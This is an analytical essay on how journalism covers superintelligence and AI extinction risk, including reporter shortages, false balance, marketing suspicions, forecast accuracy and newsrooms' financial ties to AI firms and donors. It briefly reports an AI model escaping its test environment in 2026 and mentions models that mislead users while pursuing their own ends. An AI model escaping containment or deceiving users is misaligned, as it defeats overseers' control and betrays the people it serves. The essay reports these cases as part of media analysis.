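Most news follows events, so this prediction is easy to meet. Kitzinger's list also implies, less obviously, that coverage should favour sudden forms of the danger over slow ones. Dan Hendrycks argued in Time that firms may hand decisions to machines bit by bit until nobody is in charge. No single day in that process would make a headline. A model breaking out of a test environment is a sudden event, and newsrooms treated it as one in the summer of 2026. Readers who know the subject only from the news will therefore tend to picture an escape or an attack, though many researchers think people are more likely to lose control in other ways.

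### Twenty reporters

*The Case for Journalism on AI*, written in early 2025, gives Hashim's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 more part-time. Hashim worked at Tarbell, which pays for reporters to work on AI at established outlets. The essay was partly a recruiting notice, so Tarbell's staff had some reason to stress the shortage. The estimate leaves out Tarbell's own fellows.

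Even so, a rough calculation suggests that most articles about AI come from people who mainly cover something else. Allaham and colleagues collected 42,853 articles over 34 months, or about 1,260 a month, and could retrieve only a quarter of those they had found. If 20 specialists each wrote 15 articles a month, they would produce 300.

A generalist reporter with only an afternoon can't check a claim about superintelligence, and will either trust a source or distrust all of them. A shortage of specialists would therefore lead to shallow coverage rather than little coverage. One reader of the Tarbell essay complained that reporters tend either to rewrite a press release or to express "social distaste for Silicon Valley", without giving reasons for either. The shortage of specialists is the explanation that best fits the record, since it accounts for newspapers that reported *AI 2027* without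 looking at its equations and for the missing question about Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent figure.

It also explains why some interviewers have nothing to ask. The science writer Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that when Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

Having more specialists would not necessarily make outlets more sympathetic to the idea. The editors of IEEE Spectrum knew a great deal about computers and were as rude about the singularity as anyone. Another reader of the Tarbell essay objected that it treated sceptical articles as a failure of journalism, and its writer agreed that the suspicion of marketing was "not baseless".

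### The comparison with climate change

Hashim bases his case against the press on an analogy with James Hansen's 1988 warning about the climate. He argues that reporters spent the following decades giving both sides equal time, so the public and politicians took the problem less seriously than they should have. He fears the same is happening with AGI. He writes that the people building it sincerely expect to succeed soon, and that independent scientists such as Hinton and Bengio agree. He wants newsrooms to stop calling AGI a stunt, hire more AI reporters and ask what a world with such machines should look like.

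The best-known evidence on climate coverage comes from Maxwell and Jules Boykoff. As Space Daily reported, they examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 52.7 per cent, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that its causes are entirely natural. The coverage was also an example of indexing. According to ScienceBlog, politicians overtook scientists as the most-quoted sources in 1989 and 1990, and those who wanted to delay action made scientists sound evenly divided when they broadly agreed.

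Balanced coverage misled readers in that case only because scientists weren't evenly divided. *Media Influences*, an encyclopedia article on the subject, cites a study of 928 scientific papers from 1993 to 2003 that mentioned climate change. None explicitly rejected the view that people were causing it. Many of the papers may not have addressed the question, but a serious split would have produced at least one paper on the other side.

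AI researchers have never agreed like that about superintelligence. The Asilomar panel of 2009 was mostly sceptical, and in 2023 Turing Award winners took opposite sides. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogued the sceptics' objections, many of them from leading researchers. They oppose the sceptics and sort the objections by the kind of mistake they see in each, so they had no motive to exaggerate how many experts disagree with them.

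Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's replies leave some of the sceptics' objections standing. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for AGI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of a car. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety researchers have published a great many papers, but that doesn't show the safeguards will work. Other sceptics point out that extinction requires a long series of things to happen, and that the danger disappears if any one of them fails. The reply is that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't show that it could cause extinction. They have a better answer to the claim that it is too early to worry, which is that safeguards might take longer to develop than the machines.

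The kind of evidence differs too. Hansen had temperature records and physics that went back to the nineteenth century. Nobody has observed a superintelligence.

So the Boykoffs' study supports nearly the opposite of what Hashim needs it to show. Reporters should say so when experts agree and explain the disagreement when they don't. An article that presented extinction by AI as settled science would mislead readers the way the old climate articles did, and one that dismissed it as a stunt would also mislead them.

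Hashim's claim about the harm done by false balance is also weaker than it sounds. John Fleck, a science journalist, argued in Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) that the Boykoffs had confused what scientists know about the climate with what governments should do about it. Scientists can largely settle the first question, while the second is a proper subject for debate. An earlier Inkstain post noted that polls had repeatedly found the American public already accepted the science. If so, balanced articles did less damage to public opinion than Hashim assumes, though they may have helped politicians who wanted to wait. Fleck's distinction also applies to AI, where reporters often treat doubts about a ban as doubts about the danger.

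Newsrooms did change how they cover climate change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, a study led by Lucy McAllister, examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 news sources in five countries. Its main result, according to Cosmos' *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, was that nine in ten articles accurately reported the human contribution. Historically conservative outlets were less accurate.

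The analogy works better for AGI, which Hashim was writing about, than for extinction. Researchers can measure whether machines are catching up with people, and the measurements since 2024 have supported his view.

### Is the warning an advertisement?

Many writers think the suspicion of marketing is justified, and Coxon's resignation prompted more of them to say so. Some say the warnings are insincere, while others say only that the warnings are useful to the companies, whatever the speakers believe. Readers often conclude from these accusations that the danger isn't real, but neither accusation implies that.

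Within a week of the resignation, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) thought it a waste of time to guess at their motives. She called talk of extinction "highly convenient" because it let them avoid the known harms of AI, and she found the timing suspicious, as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She added that the people who profit from AI would probably also profit from investment in making it safe.

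Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published the same day, thought Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, but that alarm could still help sell AI, since a technology that might wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. He also objected to saying that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it escaped its test environment. Such language makes a company's carelessness sound like something beyond its control. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had pointed out that the engineers turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

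Bode came closest to alleging a fraud on the public. He said the rhetoric makes the software sound more capable than it is, distances executives from their own bad choices, distracts people from failing regulators, and prepares the way for laws that protect big companies. Such laws protect them because a big company can easily afford an expensive safety test that may bankrupt a start-up.

James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, makes the most ambitious version of the argument, calling the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that AI companies make themselves indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they understand and offering to guard against it. Investors, in his view, then stop asking about profits, because ordinary business measures hardly matter for a firm building the last invention. He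 notes that since the mid-twentieth century, people have been predicting that human-level AI is five to twenty years away. He thinks this window is useful because it is near enough to justify immediate investment and far enough off to postpone accountability.

The obvious reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Turing and Good worried about machines taking control when there was nothing to sell, as did Vinge in 1993 and Bostrom in 2002. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so nobody can have invented the idea to promote them. O'Sullivan accepts this history and traces the idea back to von Neumann. He argues that companies later found a use for it, which is quite possible. But the history weakens his argument about the moving window, because a habit that researchers had for decades before these companies existed probably comes from ordinary overoptimism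 rather than strategy.

Another difficulty is that most of the industry doesn't use talk of extinction to sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. If such talk reliably sold AI, one would expect the biggest sellers to use it. Perhaps it helps only companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to raise billions on a promise about the future when they had few products. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September alarm, so by then it may not have helped even them.

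Some of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google so he could speak freely, Coxon forfeited his Anthropic shares, and Yudkowsky wants the industry shut down.

Counts of articles show that industry is the most-quoted source. If editors had generally believed the marketing theory, they would have discounted company heads and turned to independent researchers. The theory appears in columns and, if Hashim is right, in conversation, but it has had much less effect on whom reporters quote.

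### Telling belief from a sales pitch

Reporters could still test whether a particular executive's alarm is sincere by comparing what the executive says in public and in private. Someone using alarm to sell a product would sound more worried in public. Coxon said that the executives he knew sounded more worried in private. That is one former employee's account, but internal emails sometimes come out in lawsuits and could confirm or contradict it.

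People's actions also help show whether they believe their own warnings. Someone who fears extinction should accept rules that would hurt their company, but OpenAI opposed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. (Its executives could reply that it was a bad bill.) A sincere warning also should not vary with the speaker's interests. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023, as head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups, he told an interviewer he didn't think people were going to go extinct. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, or he may have found that the fear was bad for business, which would weaken the theory that such warnings are marketing.

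None of these tests is decisive, partly because a sincere person can look like a hypocrite. Someone who believes that superintelligence is dangerous and that somebody will build it anyway may decide to build it first, more carefully. From outside, that person looks the same as someone who gives this reason but is motivated by greed.

AI company leaders' fears can also be sincere and still help them raise money. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to back founders who plainly believe it. The same belief makes the founders afraid. As this selection repeats, the people running the leading companies will mostly be sincere. Ball suspects something similar when he writes that the tech giants now seem to believe their own myth.

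A message that benefits a company can still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms have a commercial reason to warn about fires, and the danger is real. A reporter whose source has a stake in the story should look for evidence elsewhere, in this case from people who don't work for AI companies and from results that outsiders can check.

### The case for caution

Editors who held back had respectable reasons, since similar predictions had failed before. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, has collected decades of them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. An archive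 that collects only failures can't show how often forecasters fail, but these forecasters were among the best qualified and they were wrong by decades.

Some recent forecasts have also been wrong. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The incorrect predictions included Musk's forecast that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

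Hinton also made a prediction that failed. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would read scans better within five years, but radiologists are still in demand. Two days after Coxon resigned, Bolt (2026) used this error to argue against the new warnings in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, on the conservative site Townhall. The error is a fair reason to distrust Hinton's timelines and his grasp of the job market, but it is little evidence about whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves.

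Editors also can't check a warning of extinction before the event, and no one would be left to check it afterward. Ball complained that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". It is accurate for an editor to treat such a number as one well-placed person's belief rather than as a finding.

But the argument from failed forecasts has become much weaker. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, and had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. He is hardly neutral, but he scored his own forecasts as well and found that he too had underestimated progress.

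FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. AI solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. More than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed at the end of 2024, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

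The error was partly arithmetical. Todd had not realised that when a score grows by doubling, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Five doublings take a score from 2 per cent, which looks like failure, to 64 per cent.

Todd's findings can be reconciled with the ledger's, in which four of five predictions failed, because the ledger mostly grades company heads and other famous optimists, and counts a forecast as a miss if it comes true a year late. Todd found that company leaders were the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who took the progress those leaders expected in six months and allowed six to eighteen months for it would have done well. So an editor was right to doubt the executives' deadlines, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that nothing much was coming. The seemingly prudent choice of deferring to the superforecasters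 would have produced one of the largest errors.

Cautious forecasts about AI's effects on the economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in output or employment by now, and there has been little.

He did not score forecasts of extinction, and fast progress affects only part of that argument. The earlier illustration multiplied chances of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, for the arrival of superintelligence, dangerous aims and victory over all resistance, to get 10 per cent. Suppose that Todd's results persuade someone to raise the chance of arrival to 80 per cent:

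0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16

Even if arrival were certain, the answer would be only 0.20. Faster progress might also change the other two figures. It could raise them by leaving less time to work on alignment, or lower them if the new machines turn out to be good at alignment research. Mathematics scores can't show which would happen. To check those figures, a reporter would have to look at how models behave when they have a chance to ignore their instructions, and at whether their makers can predict that behavior.

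## Do financial ties shape how news organisations cover superintelligence?

Many news organisations have financial ties to AI companies, and some also have them to donors who fear AI. These ties are conflicts of interest because they could sway an organisation's judgment, whether or not they do. Some critics say news organisations leave out warnings about superintelligence because of the companies' money, while others say such warnings get published because donors fund the coverage.

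Testing either theory requires predicting how a financial tie would change coverage, which is much easier for coverage of the company than for coverage of superintelligence. A newspaper that takes OpenAI's money might criticise OpenAI less. But OpenAI's leaders have said that superintelligence is coming and could be dangerous, so an editor who wanted to please them might run more stories about it.

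### Payments for articles

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. OpenAI signed one with the Associated Press in July 2023 and another with Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, that December. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is devouring the media industry*, OpenAI signed deals with the Financial Times in April 2024 and with The Atlantic and Vox Media the following month. The article puts the price of OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, at $250 million over five years.

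News organisations continued to sign deals with AI companies in 2025. The first on that year's list by Digiday, a trade publication, is between Axios and OpenAI on 15 January. The New York Times signed its first in May, with Amazon, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the reported price as $20 million to $25 million a year. Late in the year Meta signed deals with seven publishers, including CNN and Fox News, and Digiday found that all the companies would say little about the terms.

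The known payments are small compared with the publishers' other income. News Corp receives $50 million a year, which is under 1 per cent of its revenue, and the Times gets about 1 per cent of its revenue from Amazon. The payments are still attractive because the articles already exist, so nearly all the money is profit.

The worry is that a publisher will avoid offending an AI company whose licensing contract is due for renewal. The company wouldn't need to pressure editors, since journalists who know about the deal could soften their coverage without being asked. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that the market for licensing content to AI companies is forming under conditions much like those that damaged journalism before.

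Some journalists have criticised publishers' deals with AI companies in those publishers' own pages. *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024), an essay in The Atlantic, accused publishers of trading "their own hard-earned credibility for a little cash". The Atlantic announced its own deal with OpenAI the same month. Executives negotiate such deals and editors choose the essays, so the essay's publication suggests that the two sides of the business were still separate, at least that month.

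Axios is a harder case. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, is enthusiastic about AI, and CJR reports that he declared "AI will save local news" at a panel hosted by OpenAI. Yet after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Axios published some of the most alarming coverage of any outlet. Either VandeHei's enthusiasm did not influence its reporters, or someone who expects AI to be powerful enough to save local news also finds it easy to believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

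### Suing the company you cover

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and the case was still going in the autumn of 2026. Other publishers have followed. Pramas (2026), in *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI*, describes a suit by 60 publishers that together control more than 500 American outlets. His own small non-profit is one of the 60.

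A lawsuit should make a newspaper less friendly to the AI company it is suing, but the effect on its coverage of superintelligence is unclear. Convincing the judge that the software is a machine for copying articles helps the newspaper prove wrongdoing, but the damages should be larger if the software is the most valuable invention in history. The newspaper's lawyers could therefore be pleased by either a sceptical article about AI or an overexcited one.

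A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, gave a speech to news executives in 2026 called *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*. He had little doubt that generative AI was the next major technological revolution, and he spoke about why and how publishers should fight the companies behind it. Pramas wrote mainly about copyright and about damage to jobs, health, privacy and the environment. Both men could want compensation without having an opinion on the intelligence explosion.

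Many publishers now license articles to one AI company while suing another. Everything-PR's *AI licensing tracker*, a list kept by a public relations trade site, names News Corp, The New York Times, USA Today Co. and CNN among them. It also records that the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended its lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 by signing a deal with the company. Because a deal like this turns a newsroom from opponent to partner within a few weeks, researchers can compare what it published before and after.

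### Owners and advertisers

Ownership affects news coverage in general. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) traced the owners of 4,578 news websites in ten countries and measured how much each pair of sites covered the same events. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with the same immediate owner scored 0.42 on average and other pairs scored 0.04. The same two sites also scored 0.33 higher when they shared an owner.

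Much of that could come from saving money, since sites with the same owner reuse each other's articles. But Matter and Widmer found that these sites also tended to use a more similar tone, and that this link was about twice as strong for political events as for others. Reusing articles should affect both kinds of event equally, so they suspect that owners influence the slant of political news. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) adds that journalists report more commercial pressure in countries where fewer owners control the news. Neither study looked at stories about AI.

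Several owners of news organisations have money in AI. In 2025 Jeff Bezos owned The Washington Post, and Amazon, which he founded, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. That August Skydance, a film company run by David Ellison, took over Paramount, the owner of CBS News. Ellison's father Larry, who backed the purchase, co-founded Oracle, which has an enormous contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. If these ties shaped coverage, we would expect the Post to treat Anthropic more kindly and CBS to do the same for OpenAI. However, CBS ran at least three reports on Coxon's resignation. It put the main written report in its personal finance section, which could suggest the owner's influence, but a cautious editor with no financial ties might have done the same.

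Advertisers can also influence coverage. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites a study which found that American newspapers between 2000 and 2014 reported significantly less on major safety recalls when the car brand was a frequent advertiser. This evidence is about as direct as the subject allows, because a recall has a known date and affects a known model, so researchers can count which newspapers reported it. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI companies. The escapes of AI models from their test environments in 2026 would suit one, but forecasts of superintelligence would not, because there is no particular date on which a newspaper should report them.

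### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes the show's audience as small but influential. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, the company placed the show in its strategy division under Chris Lehane, its chief political strategist, and said it looked forward to using the hosts' marketing talents elsewhere in the company.

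Altman wrote that he didn't expect TBPN's hosts to "go any easier on us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). He may mean it, but The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* reported that the show's advertising business would close, which would leave the hosts largely dependent on a company they discuss. This is the strongest financial tie in this section, though listeners can easily find out who owns the show. The tie suggests that the show will treat OpenAI gently and, because it regularly covers founders and product launches, take a cheerful view of what more powerful AI would bring.

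OpenAI also gives money to newsrooms it doesn't own. In July 2026 it promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its products (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Two months later it added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for fellowships at the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026).

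In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) puts OpenAI's total funding for journalism at $25 million in cash over a few years, which makes it the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. Richard Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and he discloses that both the Project and the Institute sometimes hire him as a consultant. He thinks newsrooms should take the money but remember that OpenAI almost certainly regards it as marketing and may hope to weaken any support for regulation. He also notes that OpenAI spent about as much trying to influence a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it has given newsrooms through Lenfest.

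Most of this money helps journalists use AI rather than report on it. A local paper that builds an archive search tool with OpenAI's credits has a reason to want OpenAI to do well, but it probably wouldn't have covered superintelligence anyway.

### Money from people who fear AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, supports reporting on AI, mostly with money from people worried about the technology. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists just under $26 million received by October 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent of it. That foundation, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and has been the main funder of effective altruism's work on AI. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gave another 8 per cent, and the Future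 of Life Institute gave $150,000, or about 0.6 per cent.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. So Tarbell's biggest donors fear what AI companies are building, but could also profit if those companies do well, especially if Anthropic beats OpenAI.

Tarbell spends the money mainly on fellowships and grants. Fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom such as CBS News, Time or MIT Technology Review, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page. In 2025 each fellow received $50,000. The grants had been small, at $1,000 to $20,000 each and about $400,000 in total over four years. But in October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) first reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*.

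In *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, Roush (2026) names the first two recipients. A National Public Radio team that covers power and influence gets $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, gets $480,000. Roose wrote many of the articles on AI danger in The New York Times, including those on the 2023 extinction statement and *AI 2027*. He wrote them before Tarbell offered him anything, so the grant cannot have caused them, though they may have helped to attract it. Tarbell's priorities extend beyond danger and include lobbying, Chinese AI, jobs and the technology's "transformative potential".

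Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reports that Tarbell's rules put one "firewall" between its donors and its work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with Tarbell before and that Tarbell had not interfered.

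Sam Bankman-Fried, an earlier patron, showed the risks of relying on one rich donor. In 2022 he promised ProPublica $5 million and put about $10 million into Semafor, a new news site. His family's foundation also gave a grant to Vox's Future Perfect section. His company collapsed that November, and several newsrooms had to explain why they had taken a fraudster's money. This funding is weak evidence of an attempt to buy alarming coverage of AI, since ProPublica's grant was for reporting on pandemics.

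### Does the money buy alarm?

In October 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC. The company objected that Tarbell paid the reporter and that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, was among the groups in the story, but it did not dispute the facts. NBC added a note disclosing the connection.

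OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the institute's funding of Tarbell, even though it made up only a tiny part of Tarbell's money. OpenAI also had an obvious motive to complain, since the story was about its own conduct. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI attacked the reporter's funding instead of the findings. An executive at one partner newsroom told Tani that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, not to Tarbell.

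Semafor, which published Tani's report, had itself taken investment from Bankman-Fried. It also briefly had a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement without publishing the fellow's work. Tani disclosed the fellowship. He thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. A leading specialist in the ethics of non-profit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

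The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show that donor funding affected the fellows' articles. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' published work and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The newspaper is conservative and had previously attacked another fellowship programme with some of the same donors.

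The Examiner's examples don't support its charge very well. They include chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' electricity use. Nearly all of these are harms AI is already causing, which Timnit Gebru and others had said the extinction warnings obscured. Only one example, models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, has much to do with superintelligence. The Examiner also didn't compare the fellows' coverage with that of other AI reporters at the same outlets. If those reporters wrote about deepfakes and self-harm just as often, the fellowship made no difference to the coverage.

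*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the hostile newsletter Dossier, takes its title from its figure for Tarbell's average grant per article. It concedes that nobody has found orders to reporters, but argues that a funder doesn't need to give any because it already shapes the coverage by choosing which reporters and pitches to pay for. It notes that a panel of judges scores applications and that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

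That argument is sound but incomplete. Tarbell says it looks for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but people tend to think someone understands a subject when that person agrees with them. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, by a Tarbell employee, states the organisation's belief that society may soon face machines as good as people at nearly all mental work. Judges who hold that belief could sincerely think that an applicant who rejects it hasn't kept up with the field. To find out whether this happens, a researcher would need to compare the applications Tarbell accepted with those it refused.

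The newsletter is less persuasive about motives. It says both that Moskovitz wants to stifle AI with regulation and that he wants regulation to protect his shares in Anthropic. A shareholder in Anthropic would want reporters to leave the company alone, but Tani found that they had not. Not all sympathisers think the money is well spent. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who himself fears that AI will cause human extinction, wrote in a review of Tarbell that he was unsure more investment was needed, since he never ran short of news stories to discuss.

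Donors who don't fear extinction face the same charge. In February 2026 The Guardian began a series on AI and work with money from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, which had bought nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest* reported that The Guardian disclosed the shares only after the series began, and didn't say how many there were. The Guardian answered that a strict firewall separates its reporters from its sources of revenue. The Daily Caller News Foundation had its own grievance, though this doesn't invalidate its point about the late disclosure. Its publisher had complained, in Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media*, that AI companies were not licensing conservative outlets.

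Omidyar's other gifts show how hard it is to predict coverage from a donor's interests. The Omidyar Network (2025) pays freelance journalists a monthly stipend and leaves them in control of their work. Recipients have included Taylor Lorenz, who later accused Coxon of stirring up fear, and Brian Merchant, who regards talk of machine apocalypse as a sales technique. Another recipient, Garrison Lovely, takes the danger of extinction seriously.

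### A worked example: Vox

Vox suits a closer look because it has had ties that point in different directions and its relevant articles have clear dates.

| Tie | Began | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation money for Future Perfect | 2018 | More on global problems, nothing in particular about AI |
| Grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation to Future Perfect | August 2022 | Kindness to him and to effective altruism, perhaps more on extinction |
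| Vox Media's partnership with OpenAI | May 2024 | Kindness to OpenAI |
| Arnold Foundation money for a section on growth | December 2025 | Enthusiasm for building, including power for data centres |

Vox published its five reasons not to worry about AI in 2014, before any of these ties. It published Kelsey Piper's long explanation of the danger in December 2018, two months after Future Perfect began. The Rockefeller Foundation grant that helped pay for the section affected how much Vox published on the subject, but it didn't change what Piper thought. The foundation had no known interest in superintelligence. Vox's founders admired effective altruism and hired a writer who already shared its concerns, so the section would have covered extinction whoever had paid for it.

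The second tie, Bankman-Fried's grant to Vox, did not prevent damaging coverage of him. On 16 November 2022, days after his company went bankrupt, Piper published private messages in which he insulted regulators and suggested that much of his talk about ethics had been for show. The article disclosed the grant and said the project it was meant to pay for was on hold. By then he had no more money to give, so Vox lost no funding by publishing the article. The three months when he was still rich are a fairer test. Vox did not uncover the fraud in that time, but neither did the many newspapers that had never taken his money.

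Vox Media's partnership with OpenAI is the best test of whether financial ties shape coverage. In mid-May 2024, Vox published Piper's exposé of OpenAI's terms for departing staff, and OpenAI soon dropped the terms. Vox Media announced the partnership on 29 May. Such contracts take weeks or months to negotiate, so Vox almost certainly published a story that embarrassed OpenAI while its parent company was arranging a paid deal with it.

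Vox continued to criticise OpenAI after Vox Media signed a partnership with the company. A later Future Perfect article about OpenAI's attempt to become an ordinary for-profit company said that in some ways "things have been a bit of a mess", and that many serious people thought general intelligence was just around the corner. The article disclosed the partnership and said that Vox's reporting was independent. On this evidence, Vox showed little of the gentleness towards OpenAI that the financial tie would lead one to expect. It also treated the idea of superintelligence as seriously after the deal as before.

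John Arnold's funding of Vox's new section is a poor test of whether donors shape coverage of superintelligence, because the section is about economic policy. Radio Free's *How Vox’s new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical aligns with Silicon Valley* (2025) accuses Arnold, a former energy trader, of wanting fewer obstacles to building the power supply that AI needs. If that is right, Vox has taken money from people on both sides of the argument about how fast AI should advance.

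This comparison has a serious weakness because it relies on one exceptionally well-informed reporter, whom a contract was never likely to silence. If the deal made a junior colleague drop an idea for an article, nobody outside Vox would know. Piper left in 2025 for The Argument, a new magazine that had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. The Argument later ran the poll that showed how few voters give AI priority, a result that a donor hoping to spread alarm is unlikely to have wanted.

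### What a proper test would need

A single outlet can't settle the matter, because its coverage might have changed anyway. Researchers deal with this by comparing outlets that acquired a tie with similar ones that did not, before and after. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of articles about OpenAI were critical in one group of newspapers before they signed deals with it, and 34 per cent afterwards. In newspapers without deals, the share fell from 42 to 38 per cent over the same period. The effect of the deals would then be:

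(34 − 40) − (38 − 42) = −2

Only two of the six points would be due to the deals. The other four would be due to something that affected coverage everywhere, such as a good year for OpenAI's products.

No study has isolated an effect of licensing deals, or of any other tie, on coverage of superintelligence. The closest is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which found that pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal got 48 per cent more citations in ChatGPT than pages from publishers without one. Both firms sell services to companies that want such citations. The study measures chatbot citations rather than coverage of AI, but a publisher that believed the finding would have one more reason to keep OpenAI happy. However, pages from the same publishers also got 46 per cent more citations across all the AI search services in the study. OpenAI seems to have signed publishers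 that AI systems were already citing often, in which case the deals caused little of the difference.

A study of superintelligence coverage would also have few articles to work with. About 3 per cent of articles on AI mention danger to humanity, so a newspaper that publishes 1,000 articles on AI in a year would mention it in about 30. If that number fell to 20 the year after the newspaper signed a deal with an AI company, the deal might not be the cause, because the number could easily vary that much from year to year. Researchers would need dozens of outlets with ties to AI companies and dozens without, and large publishers without such ties are getting harder to find.

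### The dates don't fit

Licensing deals with AI companies can't explain editors' reluctance before July 2023, when the first deal was made. IEEE Spectrum scorned the singularity in 2008 and editors rejected Stephen Hawking's op-ed in 2014, both before OpenAI existed. Owners and advertisers, whose influence is older, may have contributed to that reluctance.

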